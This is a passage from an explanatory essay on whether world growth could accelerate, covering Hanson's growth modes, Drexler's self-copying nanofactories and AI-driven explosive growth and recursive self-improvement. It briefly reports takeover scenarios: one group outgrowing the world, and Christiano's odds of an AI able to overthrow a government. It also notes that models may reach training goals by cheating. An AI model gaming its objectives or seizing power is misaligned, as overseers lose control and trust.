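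Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and three steady modes fit that period badly. Garfinkel replied that a messy transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a sum of neat curves. He added that maize and potatoes from the Americas probably raised population growth after 1500, which was something of a fluke.

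They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed seven ways industrial economies differ from earlier ones, including energy, transport, education and attitudes toward commerce. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden break harder to explain, unless something made all seven change together. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries and had probably influenced one another, but granted that something about it was still mysterious. Christiano's argument is stronger here, though it doesn't explain why Britain industrialized first.

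Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (*B* = 1), when any *B* above zero produces runaway growth. Garfinkel agreed, and Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

Garfinkel and Christiano ended up closer in their views of the future than of the past. Garfinkel reasoned that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is probably above 50%, though lower than continuous acceleration would imply. Christiano summarized his conclusion from the historical record as "maybe, maybe not", but he still considered that a big change from assuming that the future will resemble recent decades.

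### Extrapolating to another mode

Hanson also forecasts the doubling time of the next growth mode. He divides industry's doubling time by each of the past speed-ups, which gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These estimates are close, but only two of them come from economic transitions. The other compares hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. The estimate from the earlier economic transition also depends on the hunting figures.

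The forecast also changed considerably as Hanson revised the model. The abstract of the September 1998 version, on Hanson's page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, gives a next doubling time of one month to four years. By May 2000 it was about two weeks, and in the abstract of the later version Hanson says the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Nearly all of the change came from the modelling, since the years between 1998 and 2000 added very little to the economic record.

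Much of the predicted speed depends on using a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry. Roodman puts the latest actual doubling of world output at nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019. With that figure, industrial growth is only about 48 times as fast as farming growth, and the next doubling time is between four weeks and five months. That would still be astonishingly fast, but the difference shows how imprecise the estimate is.

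To test the method, Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The refitted model gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but it put the midpoint of the transition at 2060 instead of 2020. It also forecast a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, while the series shows a 37-fold rise. Hanson concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates.

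With the parameters of May 2000, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Adding DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods at the same yearly rate raises the actual growth only to about 2.3-fold.

Slower growth is also a problem for the view that growth accelerates continuously. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend during the twentieth century, and that it slowed from the last few decades of that century into the early twenty-first. Roodman's median date for infinite output moves from 2031 to 2047 when he extends the data from 2000 to 2019.

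The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1960, apparently tongue in cheek. Their curve had world population reaching infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. If people produced the ideas that sped up economic growth, slower population growth may explain much of why economic growth stopped accelerating, and machines that could do research might restore the acceleration.

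Hanson's dates for the next growth mode have also held up poorly. If industry had multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did before being replaced, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067 or 2075. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" isn't much of a prediction, since most people would be dead before anyone could check it.

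A deeper weakness is that the model does not explain what causes a revolution. Roodman objects that, taken literally, it implies that every economic revolution was already under way two million years ago, growing at its own fixed rate until it became large enough to notice. Hanson does suggest that a mode might have to wait until the economy reaches some minimum size or a necessary technology becomes less expensive. He also notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, a pace the world economy did not approach until much later, so organised science may drive the industrial mode. But we cannot tell from this what the next driver would be, or why it should speed up growth by as much as the last one did.

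In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, but he still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. The extrapolation is a much weaker guide to how fast the economy would grow than to whether growth could accelerate again. When Hanson modelled machine intelligence as a specific cause, one of his estimates was growth of 45% a year. The economy would then double every 18 months, about forty times slower than the two-week doubling his extrapolation suggests.

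## The nanotechnology argument: machines that copy themselves

Hanson's growth modes don't explain why the world economy would speed up again. Drexler had already proposed a cause in *Engines of Creation*. He described a machine, far too small to see, that could copy itself in about 15 minutes.

### Why Drexler expected a sudden change

Drexler expected assemblers to avoid most of the slow progress from crude machine tools to precise ones, because atoms are ready-made standard parts. Two atoms of the same isotope are identical, so nobody has to file them to fit, as Britain's early machine-builders had to file their parts. If every atom bonds where it should, each copy is as accurate as the original, even when it is made by another copy.

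Drexler also expected an assembler to be able to make almost anything, though not every object that could exist. It would follow instructions on a tape, and a different tape would give a different product. A cotton mill, by contrast, can't make locomotives, so each new industry of the nineteenth century needed its own machinery.

Designing the products would still take time. Drexler's answer was design-ahead, which means designing things before anyone has the tools to build them. Physicists already know the laws that govern how atoms bond, so engineers could spend years simulating molecular machines on computers and have a stock of designs ready when the first assembler worked.

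*My Critique Of Drexler* quotes a passage in which Drexler compares this kind of work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed from physics alone that rockets could take people beyond the Earth. Tsiolkovsky published the main calculations in 1903 and was right, but the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957. In between, engineers learned a great deal from rocket explosions that they could not have worked out mathematically.

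Molecular machines would presumably need debugging too. Yudkowsky found the assumptions in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, properly cautious except for the assumption that a broken component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, but getting those bits to do something useful still takes an enormous amount of work. Design-ahead could shorten the wait between the first assembler and its first products, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

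### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

A machine that copies itself seems paradoxical, because it would need a complete description of itself, including the description. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains how the mathematician John von Neumann avoided this problem. The machine uses its instruction tape twice. It first follows the instructions to build a new machine with a blank tape, then copies its own tape onto the blank one without interpreting it.

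Drexler's replicator works in much the same way. The passage describing it, reprinted in full in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), lists several arms, a tape reader, some chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimates the total at under 150 million atoms, but assumes a billion to be safe. He also assumes that the replicator works at a million atoms a second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes process molecules. He thought this speed modest, since an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to move back and forth fifty million times faster.

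*time to make one copy = 1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds*

A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would make 36 copies in ten hours if it worked alone. If every copy also made copies, the population would double 36 times, reaching about 68.7 billion. Britain's capital stock took about forty years to double during the Industrial Revolution, so 36 doublings at that rate would take about 1,440 years.

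The 68 billion machines would still be easy to overlook. If they were made of carbon, they would weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total. After thirty more doublings, which would take just over eight hours, they would weigh about a tonne and a half.

The most obvious limit on this copying is feedstock. Drexler imagined the replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, which would run out. After that, the machines could multiply only as fast as somebody delivered more chemicals.

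They would also have to take in energy and get rid of heat. Suppose that placing each atom releases one electronvolt of heat, less than a third of the energy in a typical bond between two carbon atoms. A kilogram of replicators copying itself every 1,000 seconds would give off about 8 kilowatts, and a tonne 8 megawatts. Six hours after reaching a tonne, the replicators would need about 20 terawatts, roughly as much power as humanity uses today.

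Copying errors would limit a self-copying machine from the first copy. If the machine had a billion atoms to place, an error rate of one in a million would misplace a thousand atoms in every copy. For half the copies to be perfect, it could misplace no more than about seven atoms in ten billion. Living cells achieve roughly this accuracy when they copy DNA, but they rely on enzymes that proofread and repair the new strand. A design with spare parts could tolerate more errors.

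Drexler's conclusion depends much less on the exact copying speed than on whether the machine can make all of itself from materials that are easy to supply. If heat or error-checking made copying a hundred times slower, the doubling time would be 28 hours, and a single replicator and its copies would still weigh more than a tonne in about eleven weeks.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

Engineers had already studied that question for ordinary machinery. In the summer of 1980, a NASA-sponsored team meeting at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories. The design began with a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Five paving robots would first spend a year melting soil into slabs for the floor. Mining robots would then bring in lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and other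 sections would cast, cut and assemble the parts. A canopy of solar cells would provide about 1.7 megawatts of power.

Once running, the factory would make its own weight in machinery every working year. The team's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar nights. After ten working years, one seed would have grown into 512 factories. If all the machines worked together on each new factory, so that it could start helping sooner, there would be 12,367 factories.

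Freitas and Merkle make clear that the team assumed the one-year doubling time because it seemed reasonable. The team then checked that the machinery for making 100 tons a year could weigh about 100 tons. Its estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tons, with power needs of 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The study therefore shows only that a one-year doubling time was not obviously absurd.

An earlier NASA exercise showed the appeal of machines that copy themselves. A working group planned to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, 100 tons of equipment that could not copy itself would have taken 6,000 years to do the job. A self-copying plant could do it within a year after doubling its capacity 13 times.

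Most of the difficulty lay in what the engineers called closure, meaning whether a system can make everything that it is made of. A robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot has "reproduced" in a trivial sense, because somebody else made all the other parts. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery:

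| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil needed for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Like that of US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Simplified list of industrial materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the material. The last few per cent would be by far the most expensive, because their elements are scarce on the Moon. The team suggested it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth, and called these imports "vitamins".

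The design aimed to do without vitamins (parts supplied from outside) and included a microchip plant, which Freitas and Merkle put at seven tons. That looks very optimistic now that a leading chip plant costs more than $10 billion and depends on specialised suppliers in many countries.

Needing to import even a few vitamins, the parts a factory can't make itself, can limit its growth. If a factory can make 95% of its own mass, each imported ton is enough for 20 tons of factory. To grow from 100 tons to 100,000, it would need about 5,000 tons of imports, fifty times the weight of the original seed. Once every available rocket was full, the factory could grow only as fast as the rockets delivered imports, however quickly its robots worked.

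### Could one group outgrow the world?

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a group with advanced nanotechnology might not need outside suppliers. A company that writes better software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. It can't improve either supplier, so its progress depends partly on theirs. But a group whose molecular factories could build solar cells and gather raw materials from their surroundings could apply every improvement to its own production and grow independently of the world economy.

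Such a group might need only a short head start. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred teams racing to build replicators, with one team succeeding a week before the others. A week is long enough for about 600 of Drexler's doublings, so the leading team would reach the limits of its energy and materials long before the second team started.

Yudkowsky then gave reasons this might not happen. A machine might make 25%, 50% or 99% of itself, so there may be no single day when one country has self-replication and the rest don't. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves from raw materials, other countries' machines might already be copying themselves from prepared chemicals. The leading country would also have to design weapons or some other means of control, and its rivals would still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a smooth ascent to nanotechnology, mainly because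 engineering would remain difficult even if manufacturing were easy.

Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as the competitors make more of their own inputs. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50% has to wait for somebody to build a factory. If every army had molecular factories, armies could put the new battery in their weapons within minutes, and a laboratory result could set off a military crisis.

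Hanson replied by posting selections from *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), an essay he had written nine years earlier. In it, he argued that futurists habitually underestimate how much people depend on one another. The modern world is rich because of a worldwide division of labour, and a group that left it would give up those gains. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are groups that trade, and the trading groups start far ahead.

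Hanson also questioned how much cheap molecular machinery would be worth. At the time, manufacturing took up about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in it about 5%. Control over atoms would directly reduce only the 5%. Even if that capital became free, the saving would equal perhaps two years of ordinary economic growth. (This understates the benefit, since people would make things that are too expensive to make now, just as they bought far more cotton once spinning machines had made it cheap.)

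To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, one device would have to handle quality control, waste and its own breakdowns without human help. Hanson thought this would take AI far more advanced than any that existed in 1999. AI is now far more advanced, so this part of the objection is much weaker. The essay also predicted that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation, which single language models can now do. But the companies that build these models depend on a worldwide supply chain for chips and data centres, as Hanson would have expected.

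A self-sufficient group wouldn't have to be as efficient as the world economy, as long as it grew much faster. If its factories could copy themselves completely in a week, the gains it gave up by not trading would hardly matter. But if they needed even 5% of their parts from outside, the suppliers of those parts would limit how fast the group could grow. Hanson's point that "there is no general law of increasingly local production" is a good reason not to take complete self-sufficiency for granted.

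In 1999, Yudkowsky's view was fairly close to the essay's. He replied that a sudden takeover would probably need a large country, or at least a small country or a very large laboratory, unless AI could already do part of the design work.

### Smalley and the chemistry

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that assemblers could work, but Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, did not.

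Smalley accepted the arithmetic of self-replication but objected to the chemistry. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he calculated that a single "nanobot" placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make an ounce of anything. If it could copy itself every second, however, after a minute there would be enough nanobots to make 50 kilograms a second. But he argued that an atom forming a bond interacts with many atoms around it, so the machine would have to control all of them at once. There is no room for that many manipulators, which Smalley called the "fat fingers" problem. Atoms would also stick to the manipulators and not come off, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

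The two men debated this in open letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Drexler replied that assemblers would have no such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already make molecules precisely by bringing the right reactive parts together. Smalley answered that both need water, and asked how anything like them could make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that the factories would use no water or enzymes and would position reactive molecules mechanically. Smalley thought this was a fantasy, because pushing two molecules together doesn't reliably produce the reaction one wants.

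Smalley's objection about fingers was weaker than the one about water, since ribosomes build things without fingers. Biology shows that molecular machines in water can copy themselves and make proteins, but not that a dry machine could make a wide range of hard materials. There was already some evidence against the strongest version of Smalley's claim. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place, by mechanical force alone. They moved one atom at a time under laboratory conditions, so the experiment was little evidence of how fast or reliable the method could be.

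In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler concluded that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. But when the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed several scientists for *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), none suggested that the exchange had settled the matter. A Royal Society report had dismissed molecular manufacturing, though it seems to have considered mainly the earlier assemblers. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not think anyone could yet use them to predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended funding experiments.

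By the time of the argument with Smalley, Drexler had long since abandoned free-floating replicators. The idea of them had led to a popular fear of "grey goo", in which runaway machines consume the world, and Drexler complained that this fear had made the subject taboo among American officials. The replicators were also needlessly complicated, because each one would have to carry its own tape reader, computer and chemical processors. *Nanosystems* instead describes desktop factories, in which fixed rows of tiny machines pass parts to one another. Such a factory needs a supply of prepared chemicals, so it couldn't operate in the wild.

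This made the proposal safer without making it much slower. According to Drexler, a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products, including another factory, in a few hours or less. *Nanosystems* puts the time needed to double the capital stock at under 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. At that rate, a one-kilogram factory could become a million tonnes of factories after 30 doublings, in three and a half days.

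But the factories would now depend on the chemical industry. A million tonnes of these factories, each using its own weight in feedstock every 10,000 seconds, would need more than three billion tonnes a year, seven or eight times the world's output of plastics. Growth would slow to the speed at which people could build chemical plants, unless the factories built those too.

### Forty years of progress

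Even if such factories would be fast, they might take a long time to arrive. Hanson points out in *My Critique Of Drexler* that modern jets can cross the world in a day, but they didn't allow the first industrial nation to take over the world because they came much later. Hanson had earlier made a similar objection on a 1990s mailing list, answering an argument that nanotechnology would help to make better nanotechnology by saying that this kind of feedback implies only "change at some speed".

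The estimate of one to three centuries came from a rough judgement that researchers had covered 10–30% of the distance to the goal from 1986 to 2013, with no sign of acceleration. A reader replied that the estimate might be right if humans did all the work, but that advanced AI could speed up progress.

People have learned to build some things with atomic precision. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle can drag atoms across a surface, and the work took about 22 hours. At that rate, Drexler's billion-atom replicator would take more than 70,000 years to build, and even at one atom a second it would take about 32 years.

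Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney uses the same kind of microscope to make electronic devices. The needle knocks hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, and phosphorus from a gas then settles in the gaps. The group made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom in 2012 and reported a quantum processor with eleven qubits in 2025. That year, the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies also used specially designed molecules on a surface to pull hydrogen atoms off a microscope's tip, one at a time and repeatably. This is close to the mechanical chemistry that Smalley doubted, but a factory would need many types of reaction, and this is only one.

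The other main approach, which Drexler prefers as a starting point, uses biological molecules that assemble themselves. Drexler noted in 2006 that researchers could already design and make a DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day, and AI has since made it much easier to design new proteins. Some DNA structures can even copy themselves. In 2017, Nadrian Seeman, Paul Chaikin and colleagues at New York University reported a pattern of DNA tiles whose copies roughly doubled in number with each cycle of heating and ultraviolet light, reaching more than seven million after 24 cycles. But they supplied the tiles ready-made, so the experiment was closer to the robot with the missing fuse than to a factory that makes its own parts.

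Nobody has yet combined these abilities into a machine that can make most of its own components. Drexler's forecast of ten to fifty years runs until 2036, so it hasn't failed yet, but the early part of the range was too optimistic.

People disagree about why progress has been slow. Drexler told GiveWell that the lack of agreement about whether the technology is feasible was holding it back, while the physicist Richard Jones thought the science was simply hard. In 2015, Drexler and another advocate, Chris Phoenix, suggested that dangerous or transformative versions of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and an agreed path. Neither condition was met. The US government was then spending $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. The fact that no such versions appeared within the decade is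 therefore only weak evidence against Drexler and Phoenix's estimate.

The way the field has developed is evidence against self-copying machines arriving without warning. Separate groups have developed microscopes, DNA structures and designed proteins for their own purposes, and have published the results. The people GiveWell interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless there were a secret project.

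Gradual progress towards closure could still have abrupt effects near the end, though. A factory that makes 90% of itself turns one imported ton into 10 tons. At 99% it turns one into 100, and at 99.9% into 1,000. So smaller and smaller improvements in self-sufficiency could keep making growth much less dependent on outside suppliers. Judging by NASA's figures, these last few per cent would also be the hardest to achieve.

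## The AI argument: software that copies itself and does research

Copying a trained AI model takes little more than transferring a file, whereas nobody has built a factory that can copy itself. Training the model is slow and expensive, but a company has to do it only once. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that the company can then run the model wherever it has enough computing power, which spreads the cost of training over all the copies. It can also train several models and copy only the best. When its researchers find an improvement, every copy gets it with the next software update. By contrast, Henry Maudslay's workshop produced excellent toolmakers, but each had to learn the trade separately.

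The copies still need chips to run on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million AI workers at most, if each needed as much computation as a human brain. That is fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Many of those chips are already in use, so a new copy often displaces another use. Once the existing hardware is fully used, a larger AI workforce needs more chip plants, data centres and power stations, which take as long to build as any other large project.

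Better software can get more work out of existing chips, though. If a new method halves the computation a task needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. In 1800, by contrast, the invention of a better spinning machine did not make the machines already in a mill more productive.

### Labour that money can buy

Britain's mill owners could order more machines, but they couldn't order more people. In standard growth models, the resulting diminishing returns to machinery keep growth steady. Erdil and Besiroglu use a common version of such a model:

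*output = productivity × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3*

Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%. If AI can do the work, investment can double labour as well. Output then doubles, and so does the amount available for the next round of investment.

The speed of this process depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the chips needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could just reach 30% annual growth, their threshold for "explosive" growth, without any new technology beyond the AI itself. At that rate, it would double in size in about two and a half years.

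This result is fragile, because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, the model no longer gives explosive growth at 2023 prices. Computing hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years, however, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. The total cost would also be surprisingly small. At $15,000 each, an AI workforce the size of the US labour force would need about $2.5 trillion of chips, or less than 4% of the value of the US capital stock. (The estimate leaves out robots for physical work, and an order of that size would drive up the price of chips.)

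A second version of the argument adds research. New ideas have become harder to find, and on the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the US, doubling research resources eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. If doubling all the workers and machines directly raised output by 60%, the two effects together would double output (1.25 × 1.6 = 2), and growth would be steady. If the direct effect were larger, each doubling would come sooner than the last. In theory the direct effect should be close to 100%, because a second copy of every factory and worker ought to produce as much as the first. This is the same feedback that Roodman fitted to twelve thousand years of history, except that AI takes the place of a growing population.

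One objection is that people could have said similar things about earlier inventions. The economist Charles Jones observes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Electricity, cars and aeroplanes didn't noticeably speed it up either.

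Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is a good reason to doubt that any particular technology, such as fusion power, will speed up growth. But electricity and computers left people doing most of the work, and labour is the one major input that an economy can't increase by investing more. AI that could do nearly every job would remove that limit.

This is a good answer for an AI that can do nearly everything, but it doesn't cover one that can do half of what people do. Until AI gets close to full automation, the history of electricity and computers remains a fair guide. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, even with near-complete automation.

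### The slowest task

Suppose that a project takes 100 days, and that AI makes 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to less than one, but the other ten stay as they were:

*new length = 90 ÷ 100 + 10 = 10.9 days*

The whole project is about nine times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days. Cutting the slow part from ten days to five would help more, since the project would then take 5.9 days and be about 17 times faster than it was without AI.

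In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to the whole economy. They treat tasks as complements, meaning that a lot more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with perfect record-keeping still needs nurses. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and is below one when tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3.

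The gains they estimate are small. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by no more than about 2%. If AI became infinitely good at all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by only about 18%.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold. The two papers use closely related formulas, but Erdil and Besiroglu use an elasticity of 0.5 in that example. They also let people and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, while Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Putting the same numbers into both formulas shows how much each assumption matters:

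| Share of the economy automated | Elasticity | Output multiplies by, if workers stay put | Output multiplies by, if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

With 90% of the economy automated, moving workers to other jobs makes a tenfold difference. An accountant can become an electrician or a carer, but retraining takes time, so an economy would presumably start near the third column and move towards the fourth over some years. The small gains that Jones and Tonetti find are therefore most convincing for the short run.

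The right elasticity is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily American firms replace labour with machines. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because firms also give more tasks to machines when wages rise. If so, the estimates may understate the bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Neither case is a forecast, since the fast one starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the normal rate, and the slow one assumes that AI will improve no faster than earlier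 machines did. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge when machines had taken them over, a method they admit is "heroic".

Both sides agree that most of the acceleration would come late. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if AI takes over 1% of tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. The self-copying factories followed the same pattern, because the last few per cent of their parts held them back the most. Jones (2026) also warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the dangers could come before the benefits. Someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link in the chain, for instance by using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system.

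### When the research is about AI

AI research might move faster than everything else because much of it takes place inside computers. An intelligence explosion is a proposed feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

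Their case starts from how fast the supply of researchers could grow. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human thinking. If human effort grows by 4% a year, a rate 500 times as high would multiply AI effort by about 21 each year. If AI effort started at a hundredth of the human total, it would overtake human effort in about a year and a half.

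Part of this growth comes from more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, contribute roughly another factor of three. On those figures, AI would still improve ninefold a year in effective terms if training runs stopped growing, as long as researchers kept finding better methods at the same rate.

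Recent disclosures suggest that algorithms have mattered even more than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits them with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also gives the company's record of how well its models predict text. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish added that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" may leave out the very largest models.

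Finding a better algorithm takes chips too, however, because researchers have to try their ideas out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

*software progress = research labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45*

If AI quadruples the research labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress only about doubles. Some algorithms also show their full value only in very large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might never discover it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but expects it to slow the feedback only slightly.

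There is now some direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. But in the report, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

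According to Tadepalli, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more chips to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that allowing for those chips cuts AI's share to under half. In a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up, which came in late 2025, may have come from the same change in training method, made later.

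These explanations can all be partly true. How much each contributes matters because only AI's share feeds back on itself. Adding chips depends on construction, and a company can adopt a new training method only once.

### Why mathematics moved first

In 2023 the best AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel traces this sequence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and counts hundreds of important results on questions that had occupied leading researchers for decades.

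Mathematics has almost no delay like the ten days that AI couldn't shorten. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line. Thousands of copies of a model can try different approaches at the same time, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Computer checking also makes it easy to train models on mathematics, because the training process can reward correct answers automatically.

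Proving things is only part of mathematics, though. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability, and that AI research depends on that ability even less. A laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, and cares much less about why. Patel cites an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI has been good at that kind of tireless searching in mathematics.

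People disagree about whether AI research is as easy to check as a proof. One critic in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) objects that most of the difficulty lies in defining a goal that a model can't reach by cheating. Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, above all how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore score well on the cleanest measure available and still be poor at much of what people want from it.

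Patel's examples also show how uneven the progress is. A model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel expects that narrow AI that excels at AI research will soon produce AI that isn't narrow.

Research that needs physical experiments is much harder to speed up than mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect computer science and computational biology to speed up a great deal, and particle physics and drug development much less. A century of progress in a decade would require a tenfold speed-up, but if thinking takes 30 of a project's 100 days and experiments take the other 70, instant thinking would make the project only about 1.4 times faster. Better thinking could still help researchers choose more promising experiments or replace some with simulations. Laboratories could also run more experiments at once, but people would have to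 build and equip the extra laboratories unless robots could do it.

Atomically precise manufacturing would probably fall between these cases, since AI could do much of the design but somebody would still have to test the chemistry.

### How soon

Forecasts made in the same month of 2026 differ a great deal. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In an interview, Paul Christiano, who had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky, gave a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed development down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

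Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but does not expect a single laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work at once. He does expect jobs to change radically (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). His view is compatible with very fast progress in the laboratory if everything outside it moves slowly.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) contains the clearest statement of the disagreement. In it, Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on explosive growth, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about whether AI could keep improving itself for long on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. In such a loop, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil put the chance of this loop happening within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

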